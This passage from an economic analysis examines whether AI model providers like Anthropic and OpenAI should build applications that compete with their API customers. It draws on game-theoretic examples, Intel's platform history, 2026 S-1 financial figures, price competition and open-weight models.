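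But a provider doesn't always need its own product to get this information. Kshirsagar argues that AI companies can already see from API use which applications are succeeding, and an application firm could agree to share its users' corrections in return for a better model or a lower price. A provider that does run its own product may still not get the information, because business customers may refuse to let it train on their work. Narayanan and Kapur call the cycle in which customers' data improves the model and attracts more customers "as-yet-unrealized". They add that this could change if even one customer in each industry accepted a good enough offer.

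Joint training harms other customers if it fits the model too closely to one harness. A model trained mainly with Anthropic's own file-editing tools might make more mistakes with another company's, even though both companies are paying for the same model. The provider's product would then look better partly because the provider had made competing products slightly worse. Testing the model with several outside harnesses during training would reduce that risk.

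### Better adaptation against the freedom to switch

Xu and colleagues work out when common ownership of a model and an application is worthwhile. In their model, one provider sells to one application firm, and a second provider arrives in the second of two periods. The application firm decides how much effort, Q, to spend on adapting the model for its users. More effort makes the product better, and people use it in proportion to its quality, so Q also measures use. The firm receives θ for each unit of use and pays the provider a fee of w. Its profit in the first period is

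(θ − w)Q − cQ²/(1 + η)

where c measures how hard the model is to adapt, and η is the provider's "openness", meaning how much information, tooling and access it offers to make adaptation easier. The firm does best by choosing

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c.

If the two firms merge, the fee disappears. The merged firm keeps θ from every use instead of θ − w, so it puts more effort into adaptation. This is the double-margin problem again, but here the fee lowers quality instead of raising the price.

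In the second period, the application firm can stay with the first provider or switch. Experience with the first provider's model divides the cost of adapting it further by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is the first period's use and k is the strength of learning. That experience doesn't carry over to a new provider's model, but whatever the first provider disclosed publicly does, and it lowers the cost of adapting the new model. An independent firm can choose the better option, while the merged firm has to keep using its own model.

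The paper illustrates its results with θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Putting these values into its formulas gives the results below. At all three levels of learning, the first provider would rather charge the high fee and let an independent customer leave than compete to keep it. "Joint profit" means the combined profit of the first provider and the application firm.

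| Strength of learning (k) | Joint profit, separate firms | Joint profit, merged | Users' surplus, separate firms | Users' surplus, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 103.8 | 39.1 |
| 0.15 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 103.8 | 92.9 |
| 0.18 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 103.8 | 107.7 |

With no learning, merging is bad for everyone in the table. The merged firm puts twice as much effort into adaptation in the first period, but then cannot switch to a model that would have been much cheaper to adapt. With strong learning, it gains more from experience than it loses by being unable to switch. In the middle row, the firms would choose to merge, but their users would be worse off.

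The result depends on some strong assumptions. Learning makes the application firm better at adapting the AI model but never improves the model itself, so the paper leaves out the main benefit that supporters of feedback expect. Including it would probably make a merger look better. The paper also assumes only one application firm, so it covers a provider buying Harvey but not one competing with it. Finally, it assumes the merged firm can never use a rival's model. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let the merged firm use the new provider's model for some of its work, and society does better than when the firm uses only its own. Tunguz's advice to resell other companies' models would give a provider much the same freedom.

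### Faster adoption, and customers who stay

A model provider can speed up adoption by building a product for an industry that has no good one yet. The provider has more reason than an application firm to consider the benefits to other industries that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, so it may fund a first product that shows hospitals or insurers what is possible, even if that product makes little money. Placing engineers inside client firms serves a similar purpose. Narayanan and Kapur see this as a way for providers to earn money from helping clients change how they work, which may be a large business for some years and then shrink.

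This is also an argument for acting early. Kshirsagar and Chen expect that the companies whose products businesses adopt in the first few years will be hard to replace, because customers spend months connecting the software to their systems, train their staff on it and sign multiyear contracts. Jensen, in *No, Anthropic isn’t going to replace all other tech companies*, recounts that IBM passed up packaged business software in 1972. Five of its engineers left to found SAP, and IBM later spent years trying to win the market back. Jensen uses the story to argue that AI companies will fail to take over applications, but it also shows how much a supplier can lose by waiting.

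Companies that sell access to their models have trouble keeping customers. Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* quotes an announcement from the AI assistant company Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek v4 and expected to save millions of dollars. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sends simpler requests to cheaper models. At an event hosted by the investment firm Battery Ventures, some participants said it was normal for a start-up to begin with Anthropic or OpenAI and move to open-weight models once it knows what its customers want, though the move is apparently harder than it sounds.

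A provider with its own product is less exposed to this. A law firm that has used the product for two years will have stored its documents, instructions and past work there, and its lawyers will know how to get good results from it. Anthropic's Claude Tag, which launched in June 2026, goes further by working with a company's teams much as a colleague would. Narayanan and Kapur warn that such a system could absorb so much unwritten knowledge that it becomes an employee the company can't fire. They also doubt that any of this will be easy for independent providers, because Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already buy.

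Whether customers benefit depends on why they stay. If they stay because the provider has made a better product by training the model and the harness together, they gain from its entry even though it profits. If they stay because leaving would lose them two years of stored work, the provider can raise its price or let the quality slip, and being able to switch models no longer protects them. Narayanan and Kapur want rules on portability before this kind of dependence forms. A law firm could also demand in its first contract that it can take its files and instructions elsewhere, but the easier it is to leave, the less building the product protects the provider.

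## The case for entering a few markets under stated limits

A provider could build products for only a few markets, announce which ones, and give application firms in other markets a reason to believe it will stay out. It would hope to profit from its own products in those few markets while its customers keep investing everywhere else. But a promise to enter only some markets is as easy to break as a promise to enter none, and it can be harder for outsiders to check.

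### How much entry pays

In the example of 100 niches, the provider earned 600 if everyone trusted it to stay out and 224 if everyone expected it to enter everywhere. Now suppose it can credibly promise to enter only a share p of the niches. It picks them at random after the products exist, so no application firm knows in advance whether its niche will be picked.

An application firm earns 4 if the provider enters its niche and 25 if it doesn't, so on average it expects 25 − 21p. Building costs run evenly from 0 to 25, which means that 100 − 84p firms go ahead. The provider earns 14 from each product it competes with and 6 from each one it leaves alone, or 6 + 8p on average. Its total is

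(100 − 84p)(6 + 8p) = 600 + 296p − 672p²

which is highest when p is about 0.22. The last column of the table shows what the provider would gain in one year by breaking its promise and entering every niche where a product exists.

| Share of niches entered | Products built | Provider earns | Application firms earn, after building costs | One-year gain from breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
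| 0% | 100 | 600 | 1,250 | 800 |
| 10% | 92 | 623 | 1,049 | 660 |
| 22% | 82 | 633 | 831 | 509 |
| 44% | 63 | 600 | 497 | 282 |
| 100% | 16 | 224 | 32 | 0 |

At the best limited rate of entry, the provider earns only 33 more than if it never entered, and the application firms lose 419. At rates above 44%, the provider would do better to stay out.

The weaker temptation to break a limited promise may matter more than the extra 33. A provider that promises to enter only 22% of niches and then enters more gains less than one that breaks a promise to stay out completely, so it is worse off by the second year of mistrust instead of the third. A limited promise should therefore be easier to keep, provided that application firms can tell when the provider has exceeded the limit.

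But no real provider would choose its markets at random. If it names them in advance, application firms in those niches expect to earn only 4, and 16% of them build anything. The provider then earns an average of 2.24 from each named niche (16% of 14) instead of the 6 it would earn by staying out. Naming a niche is worthwhile only if the provider can build a product where no application firm has and earn at least 4.5 from it after costs. This suggests a provider should name markets where it can build something good without first watching a customer do it. Programming is the obvious candidate, since the providers employ thousands of programmers who can test the product at work.

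### How Intel reassured its partners

Intel faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it made the processors in most personal computers. A processor is useless without the parts and software around it, and other companies made most of these. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) examines how Intel decided which of these markets to enter. Gawer and Henderson found that Intel did not think it had the skills to enter them all, so it had to encourage many other firms to enter. Those firms had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested.

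Intel entered some markets close to the processor. It made chipsets, which connect the processor to memory and the rest of the machine, and motherboards, the main circuit boards. A new processor sells slowly if no board supports it, and outside suppliers could have less reason than Intel to hurry because they were still making money from parts for the previous generation. By making its own chipsets and motherboards, Intel could have them ready when it launched a processor. Doing so also took sales from Taiwanese board makers that were helping Intel sell processors.

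In most other markets, such as printers and the great majority of software, Intel left the products to other companies and tried to make them easier to build. One of its attempts to go further was a graphics chip, the i740, launched in 1998. It struggled against chips from specialist companies, and Intel stopped selling separate graphics chips the next year.

Gawer and Henderson emphasise that Intel used its organisational structure and processes as commitment mechanisms, arrangements that make a promise hard to break. The Intel Architecture Lab, a research group, worked on the connections between the processor and other firms' products, including USB and the PCI standard for expansion cards. The lab succeeded if many firms built products that made people want faster computers. It did not have to make a profit, but the divisions that sold chipsets and motherboards did. Managers called selling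 more processors "Job 1" and earning money from complementary products "Job 2".

Intel can still enter a market if it keeps the two jobs apart, but the separation leaves some managers who will fail at their own work if partners stop trusting the company. If a product division wanted to sell modems, the lab's staff could object that modem makers would then refuse to support Intel's next standard, and the staff would have a personal interest in winning the argument.

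Intel also let other firms use its intellectual property in these standards without paying royalties. If Intel had charged a scanner company $1 for every USB port, the company would have had to worry that Intel would raise the fee to $5 after the company had designed all its scanners around USB. A free licence removes this form of hold-up.

Outsiders could verify the licence much more easily than the organisational structure. Anyone could read the licence, but a modem maker couldn't see who was winning arguments inside Intel, and the chief executive could overrule the lab. The licence did not help a motherboard maker once Intel was selling motherboards. Intel could also hurt its partners in other ways. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of withholding technical information from three computer companies that were in patent disputes with it, and Intel settled in 1999.

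The study explains how Intel tried to reassure its partners, but we don't know how many of them would have built their products anyway. Intel's restraint was also easier to believe because its processors were so profitable, and every good scanner or game that another firm made gave people a reason to buy an Intel processor. An AI provider is in the same position only if selling access to its models is as profitable.

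### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's customers have been asking the same question Intel's partners did. In June 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* described customers and partners who increasingly feared the company's power as it launched apps that competed with theirs.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026) reported the company's statement that it may compete with such start-ups from "time to time" in "select categories". The statement doesn't name the categories, limit their number, or commit Anthropic to giving notice. Although it sounds like the middle position, Anthropic could do almost anything, including launching a product for insurers next month, without contradicting it.

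In the example, application firms still don't know p. If they guess 10%, they build 92 products, and if they guess 44%, they build 63. The statement is useful mainly as a warning, since no firm that has read it can reasonably assume Anthropic will never enter its market.

OpenAI once seemed to promise much more. In May 2023 Raza Habib, who ran the developer-tools company Humanloop, published notes from a meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Habib, Altman said that OpenAI would not release products beyond ChatGPT and would otherwise avoid competing with its customers. Humanloop later took the notes down at OpenAI's request. (Much of Humanloop's team joined Anthropic in 2025.) OpenAI now sells a programming tool, Codex, and has a healthcare sales team.

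The promise was easy to check, since anyone could see that OpenAI had gone beyond what Habib described. But it was informal and second-hand, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers by breaking it. OpenAI's discounts reportedly won several companies from Anthropic, including Replit, whose programming tools compete with Codex. That is only one case, but it suggests that application firms may care more about a lower price this year than about a broken promise from three years ago.

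Google could hardly promise to stay out of applications, since it has sold office software for two decades. It offers reassurance instead by hosting Anthropic's models on its cloud alongside its own, which customers can check in the list of models. Google has some reason to continue, because it would lose hosting revenue if it stopped and it owns shares in Anthropic. This protects an application firm's choice of model, but it doesn't stop Google from competing for the firm's customers.

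### The Claude Marketplace

Anthropic's clearest gesture towards its customers so far is the Claude Marketplace, which it opened in March 2026. Large companies often commit in advance to spending a set amount with Anthropic. The marketplace lets them spend part of that money on other firms' products built on Claude, and Anthropic takes no commission. A bank that had committed $10 million but needed only $8 million for its own use of Claude could spend the rest on Harvey without asking its finance department for a new budget.

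The marketplace lists direct rivals, including Harvey and Replit. A company that wanted to drive them out of business would not normally help them find buyers.

Listing them is also in Anthropic's interest, because it still collects access fees if the bank's lawyers choose Harvey over Anthropic's legal plugins. The arrangement also gives Harvey a reason to use Claude for work it might otherwise send to OpenAI or Google.

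Every seller on the marketplace can see whether Anthropic has deducted a commission, so that part of the commitment is easy to check. But Anthropic could start charging one later with little loss, because a seller that already depended on the marketplace for new clients would probably pay 5% rather than leave. Taking no commission is also not a promise to stay out of any market, so Anthropic could keep the commission at zero and still release a better legal product.

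Anthropic has made a stronger commitment with the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting AI models to outside data and software. It published the protocol in 2024 and handed it over to a foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation a year later. Intel did something very similar with PCI and USB. Competitors can use the protocol, and Anthropic can't decide alone to start charging for it. But the protocol also lets Claude connect directly to a law firm's document store, which makes it easier for Anthropic to compete with legal software companies. Intel's partners could use its free standards to make products that Intel didn't make, while Anthropic's partners may find that their customers use the protocol to go directly to Claude.

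The markets a provider has avoided so far are even weaker evidence. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* notes that Anthropic has concentrated on businesses and programming and declined to offer image generators, AI browsers or shopping tools. EMARKETER expects only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. With so few consumers, Anthropic gives up less by leaving shopping to others than it would by leaving law to them, so its absence from shopping tools is very little evidence of what it will do in legal software.

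### Making a broken promise expensive

A contract could do more than any of these gestures. In the example, the provider gains 8 by entering a niche after a product exists, so a penalty of 9 would keep it out. The application firm would lose 21 from entry, so it should be willing to pay for the protection. For instance, OpenAI might promise an insurance software company not to sell a claims-processing product for three years, and to pay a fixed sum if it does.

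The two companies would have to agree on what counts as such a product. If ChatGPT gets better at reading claims because the model has improved, OpenAI will not want to pay a penalty, although the insurance software company may lose as many customers as it would to a product built for insurers. A contract can more easily cover what outsiders can observe, such as a dedicated sales team or a product marketed to insurers. Competition authorities might also object to a supplier's agreement not to compete with its customer.

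Owning part of an application firm also gives a provider a reason not to compete with it. OpenAI's start-up fund led Harvey's first funding round in 2022. But the provider would have to own more than 38% of a firm that stood to lose 21 to cancel out its own gain of 8, and an early investor is unlikely to have nearly that much after several large funding rounds. A stake that large would also worry other firms in the niche, such as Legora, which would have little reason to trust a provider that owned two-fifths of Harvey.

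A provider could copy Intel's structure by putting its own applications in a separate division that pays the same price for the model as everyone else and can't see customers' data. An outside auditor could check both rules. Creating a separate company isn't enough. The OpenAI Deployment Company is one, but it exists to sell OpenAI's services, whereas Intel's lab existed to help other firms succeed.

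Anthropic's unusual ownership could, in principle, support a long-term promise. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a company they own together. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Impatient shareholders would therefore find it hard to force the company into new markets. The law also requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

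Harvey could argue that it belongs in that last group. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake, not customers, can sue over the balance. The trustees could replace directors who broke a promise to application firms. But their main concern is whether AI benefits humanity, and they might see cheaper legal software from Anthropic as consistent with that. The founders' control makes it easier for them to keep a promise, but it doesn't let anyone else enforce it.

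The remaining concern is losing customers. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by use. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that this exposes the company to falling token prices. Many of these customers can also reduce their spending without waiting for a subscription to end. According to Sacra, the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. If one of them was an application firm, Anthropic would have good reason to hesitate before entering its market.

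Smaller firms have much less influence. Sacra counts more than 11,900 Anthropic customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Together they brought in $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, or 0.006% of Anthropic's revenue, so senior management might not notice if one left. They would have to leave together to have much influence, but a company that makes software for dentists may not react when Anthropic enters the market for tax software.

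Rapid growth weakens the threat further. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at around 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year ago, including those who have since left, now spend about nine times as much in total. Anthropic also held $112 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Kedrosky, so it could survive a bad year. But a company that expects its customers to keep spending more would lose a lot of future revenue by driving them away. Fear of losing customers probably protects the largest application firms today and might protect the others once growth slows.

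### Facts that would decide between the three positions

The example shows fairly precisely where the three strategies diverge. If application firms believe the provider, some limit always earns it more than entering everywhere. The case for unlimited entry therefore depends on promises not being credible, on application firms building regardless, or on the provider being able to make good products without them. The choice comes down to several questions of fact:

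- How much can a provider earn by selling access? If access earned 1 per niche instead of 6, and entry still earned 14, the best share of niches to enter would rise from 22% to 56%. If access earned more than about 7.6, the provider would do best to stay out completely.
- Do specialised products still add much to a general model? If a law firm gets equally good work from Claude alone, the provider takes Harvey's customers without ever deciding to enter the legal market, and no promise about legal products would prevent it.
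- Do application firms really build less when they fear entry? If all 100 firms built their products anyway, the provider would earn 1,400 by entering every niche, and restraint would be a gift to its customers.
- Can a provider make a better product than the firms already in the market? If it can, staying out deprives users of something valuable.
- Do customers leave a provider that competes with them, and can they find another that doesn't?
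- Can anyone enforce a limit? If neither contracts nor the law can stop a provider from degrading a rival's access or learning from its data, an application firm has less reason to rely on a promise about which markets the provider will enter.

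## Whether selling access to models can pay for them

Until Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, outsiders could only guess how much a provider earns from selling access. If selling access is profitable, a provider can leave applications to its customers. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the model, access can't pay for training the next one, and the provider has to make its profit elsewhere.

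Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing booked years ahead, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

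The table combines these results with figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended filing. Computing here includes serving customers and developing new models.

| Anthropic in 2026, $ billions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
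| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

In early 2025 Anthropic was spending $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending 58 cents.

### What it costs to answer a request

The commodity argument depends on the cost of running a model for customers, not the cost of training it. Citing the prospectus, Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, or a gross margin of 85%. Palazzolo highlights this margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

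Other figures are lower. According to Parekh, Anthropic has told partners that its gross margin on existing models is about 75%. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) inferred a margin of about 44% for the second quarter from data on computing. Gross margins depend on what a company counts as a cost of sales. A company that counts the cost of free users as marketing, for example, reports a higher gross margin but the same profit. Even at 44%, customers would be paying $1.79 for every dollar of serving cost, far more than the one dollar that the Bertrand paradox predicts.

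But the gross margin also has to pay for training. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, roughly $6.5 billion of it on things other than serving customers, presumably in large part new models. If Anthropic charged customers only what it cost to serve them, sales would leave nothing to cover that $6.5 billion.

Revenue from selling access could stop covering the cost of the models long before prices fell that far. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, was 15% in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Cutting all its prices by 15% would therefore have wiped out the adjusted profit unless customers had used more.

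### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar on a computing bill of that size, it would need revenue of about $120 billion. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. (The comparison is rough, because some of the money may pay for equipment that lasts for several years.)

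Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of its infrastructure contracts by value. At the end of September, it had only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, and many of its customers can leave at short notice.

This mismatch gives Anthropic a strong reason to want customers who stay, which is one attraction of building its own applications. But it can also get such customers by selling access on longer contracts. It has been offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, and these deals don't require it to compete with anyone.

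### How much of the revenue is access

In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. The pay-by-use figure includes sales of applications as well as access to models, because large organisations that use Claude itself pay a fee for each seat and then pay for their usage at API rates. A bank whose programmers use Claude Code therefore adds to the pay-by-use total, as Harvey does.

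Anthropic's computing bill for the nine months was $18.8 billion. Revenue from access sold for use in other companies' software would cover that bill only if it made up at least 72% of the usage-based revenue. If it made up half, it would fall about $5.7 billion short. The threshold would be somewhat lower for a company that sold only access, because it wouldn't need computing to serve subscribers.

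The revenue split probably also understates how much people use Anthropic's own applications. Parekh describes tests in which the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Anthropic's $200 monthly plan buys about five times as much use, valued at API prices, as OpenAI's. A heavy subscriber can therefore pay far less per token than an application firm that buys access at the list price, which makes it harder for the firm to match the price of Anthropic's own product.

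OpenAI has filed for a share sale confidentially, so it has published no equivalent accounts. Parekh reports that the company expects to spend well over its total revenue on computing this year. Revenue from access and ChatGPT combined evidently doesn't cover the cost of OpenAI's models, but this is weak evidence about access alone, because OpenAI also serves the more than a billion people who use ChatGPT each week, many of whom pay nothing.

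### The price war of 2026

The venture investor Mary Meeker warned in May 2025 that general models might become a commodity business. That September, TechCrunch compared the model companies' position to "selling coffee beans to Starbucks". The beans are a small part of the price of a cup, and Starbucks can buy them from another grower. If the comparison is right, application firms should be able to switch models easily and should use that to force prices down.

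Switching has turned out to be easy. Parekh writes that Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic but moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI after OpenAI offered it more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. The change took hours of coding and a few days for its products, less time than Replit had spent negotiating an earlier contract with Anthropic. At Rippling, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the engineers' coding work in May and OpenAI's handled 16%. OpenAI's share has since risen to 52%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, and Parekh puts Anthropic's at 18%.

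Parekh points out that firms like Replit are the most sensitive to price, because their margin is the difference between what their users pay and what tokens cost. This weakens the case for leaving niches to customers, because the firms that would gain most from a provider staying out of their markets are also among the quickest to switch to a cheaper provider.

OpenAI has also used the price of access to its models to promote its own application, Codex. It offered the training company DataCamp 40% off the models if DataCamp used Codex instead of Claude Code. An independent maker of programming tools can't match that offer because it has no model of its own to discount.

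Some of Anthropic's losses came from its own pricing policy. The Information reports that Anthropic is strict with customers who have used up the tokens they bought, while OpenAI is more flexible. Anthropic had given Replit a discount but would not extend it unless Replit promised to spend more.

Lower prices have had little effect on Anthropic's total revenue so far. The company estimates that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.4% of what it would otherwise have earned. Prices have continued to fall since. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and its successor costs 20% less.

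Discounts of this size don't show that access has become a commodity. If OpenAI's serving costs were the same as Anthropic's 15 cents per dollar of sales, it could take 30% off and still have a gross margin of 79%. Margins that high also leave room for prices to fall much further if both companies decided to compete for every customer.

### What open-weight models do to the price

Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can limit prices even when few customers use them. Suppose an open model does a job for $10, and Claude does it well enough to save another $15 of an employee's time. Anthropic can then charge up to $25. If a better open model comes out at the same price, so that Claude saves only $5 of the employee's time, the limit falls to $15, even if the customer never stopped using Claude.

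Open models are improving. In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July. American hosting companies offer it without retaining customers' data, which removes one common objection to Chinese models. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, told Axios that some open models are as good "without the price tag".

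Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that individual models are commodities but argues that the companies can still profit by staying ahead. The cost of any given level of capability falls about tenfold a year by one estimate he cites, and thirteenfold by another. At the slower rate, a model that keeps its price for six months then faces equally good competition at less than a third of that price, so its provider needs to have replaced it by then.

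Anthropic seems to be doing this. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that over 80% of its revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. That fits Nicolas's argument but doesn't prove that customers pay for the lead, because they would also move to a new version if it were just cheaper. If Nicolas is right, selling access can be profitable, but only for a company that keeps spending heavily on research.

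### Signs of pricing power

Anthropic has raised some prices without obvious harm. In April 2026, according to Parekh, it stopped letting heavy users of other companies' AI agents run them on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. For those who then had to pay by use, this was in effect a price rise. Revenue still grew by 144% that quarter. In July Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, cited the company's pricing power among its reasons to sell shares before OpenAI did. (They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells financial research on AI companies to investors.)

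The second quarter was an easy test, though, because demand was growing so fast that Anthropic could lose many customers without visible effect. The third quarter was harder because OpenAI was offering large discounts. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47%, which is still very fast for a company that was refusing to match them.

Price may not explain the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it largely to quality, saying that users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable users. If he is right, models were not interchangeable in the third quarter, because customers acted on differences in quality. But a provider's business is still risky if it can lose its advantage in three months.

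Customers may also cut their spending without switching to a rival. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% of the companies had used AI to cut their costs by less than 10%.

### Who leads the market

Menlo Ventures' estimate, which put Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI, is now almost a year old. More recent measures count different things:

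- Businesses that pay. Data from Ramp showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, Axios reports. By late October the two were level, according to Parekh. Ramp sees only companies that use its spending platform. A count of customers also gives a firm with one subscription the same weight as Replit.
- Tokens. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna third by tokens processed in one week of August and Claude Opus 5 ninth. OpenRouter itself warns that tokens don't translate directly into users or spending, and a cheap model can process a great deal of text for little money.
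- Revenue. Parekh writes that Anthropic was about 50% larger than OpenAI over the summer. This includes consumer subscriptions, so it isn't a share of the market for access. Anthropic's practice of counting cloud sales in full, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) highlight in *Anthropic, First Read*, also flatters it in any comparison with a company that counts only its own share.

These suggest that Anthropic led in revenue from businesses during 2026 and that OpenAI has been catching up. None of them separately measures what application firms spend on access to models, which is the market that matters most in deciding whether to build products for particular industries.

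Individual application firms may have become less important to Anthropic. In 2025, two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue. Investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both programming tools, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). No customer reached 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest accounted for 21% of revenue in the third quarter, compared with about 25% over the nine months. The largest buyers may have been moving away, or revenue from other customers may have been growing faster.

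### Revenue that would have come anyway

Even a complete breakdown of a provider's revenue into access and applications would not show how much it gains by building its own products. Suppose a company sells a programming tool for $100 a month per user and spends $60 of that on Claude. If one user switches to Claude Code and pays Anthropic $100 a month, Anthropic can report $100 more in monthly application revenue, but its total monthly revenue rises by only $40 because the tool company now spends $60 less on Claude.

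If that user's requests had been going to an OpenAI model, the whole $100 would be new revenue for Anthropic. If the tool company is angry enough to move its other nine users to OpenAI, Anthropic loses another $540 and would have done much better without the extra subscriber. The growth of Claude Code therefore doesn't measure how much Anthropic gained by entering the market.

The figures can also understate the benefits of selling applications. Sacra describes customers who begin with a subscription and spend more as they delegate more work to the models. A firm might try Claude Code, like the results and then build its own software on the API. Anthropic would record that as usage-based revenue, even though the customer came through Claude Code.

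To separate these effects, we would need to know what application firms bought before and after a provider entered their market, and what similar firms bought in markets the provider did not enter. Only scattered cases are public. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic's legal tools entered its market. Anthropic's accounts don't show how much this cost the company, or whether its new legal customers were worth more than what it lost.

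## Whether general models make specialised products unnecessary

An application firm will keep buying access to a model only while it can add something that its customers can't get from the model directly. Supporters of the three positions disagree about how much firms will be able to add. Those who want providers to stay out expect the additions to remain valuable and to require people who know the industry. Many supporters of entry expect each new model to provide more of these additions itself, until the application firm is just reselling access to the model.

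An application firm may add four things:

- Special training. The firm fine-tunes a model on examples from one field, such as customer-service conversations that ended well.
- Private data. This is material that the general model hasn't seen and can't find on the open web, like a law firm's past contracts or the notes that legal publishers add to court decisions.
- Workflow, with permissions and records. The firm's software takes the work through the right steps, shows each user only the files they may see, and records who approved what.
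- Responsibility for errors. The firm has its product certified, or promises in the contract to pay for certain mistakes.

### Which of these a better model replaces

Special training is the most exposed of the four because it improves the quality of the answers, and so does a better general model. The legal market suggests that buyers don't put much weight on special training. According to Asplund (2026) in *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*, Harvey trained its own versions of models while Legora built on general ones, and some law firms now have contracts with both and move seats between them.

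Even a very capable model can't replace private data. It can't deduce the terms of a client's 2019 settlement, for example, if it has never seen the agreement. But the data often belongs to someone other than the application firm. *Legal AI* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, lists Westlaw, Practical Law and two document-storage systems among the sources that Anthropic's legal plugins connect to Claude. A publisher that owns a legal database can charge for it whichever product the lawyer uses, but an application firm that only passed the data along loses that part of its business when Claude connects to the source directly.

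Better models make some workflow software unnecessary, but not all of it. Early legal products had to split long contracts into pieces because the models couldn't process a whole one, and longer context windows made that code unnecessary. But software is still needed to stop lawyers on one side of a merger from opening the other side's files, because that rule has to be enforced every time and a model that usually follows it isn't good enough. Foundation Capital warns founders that they will rarely know in advance which of their work will last and which is "temporary scaffolding".

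Better models make it cheaper for a company to accept liability for its product's mistakes. Suppose a contract-review product misses a serious clause in one contract out of 1,000, and each miss costs the client $50,000. A company that promises to cover these losses should expect to pay $50 per contract. If a new model reduces the misses to one in 10,000, the expected cost falls to $5. A company would still have to promise to cover the losses, but at $5 per contract a model provider might be as willing to do so as a specialised company like Harvey.

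### The first specialist models

In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year Li and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, using questions about the figures in company reports. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. The result shows that general improvements can outweigh financial training data, but not that such data is useless, since GPT-4 was probably far more expensive to train.

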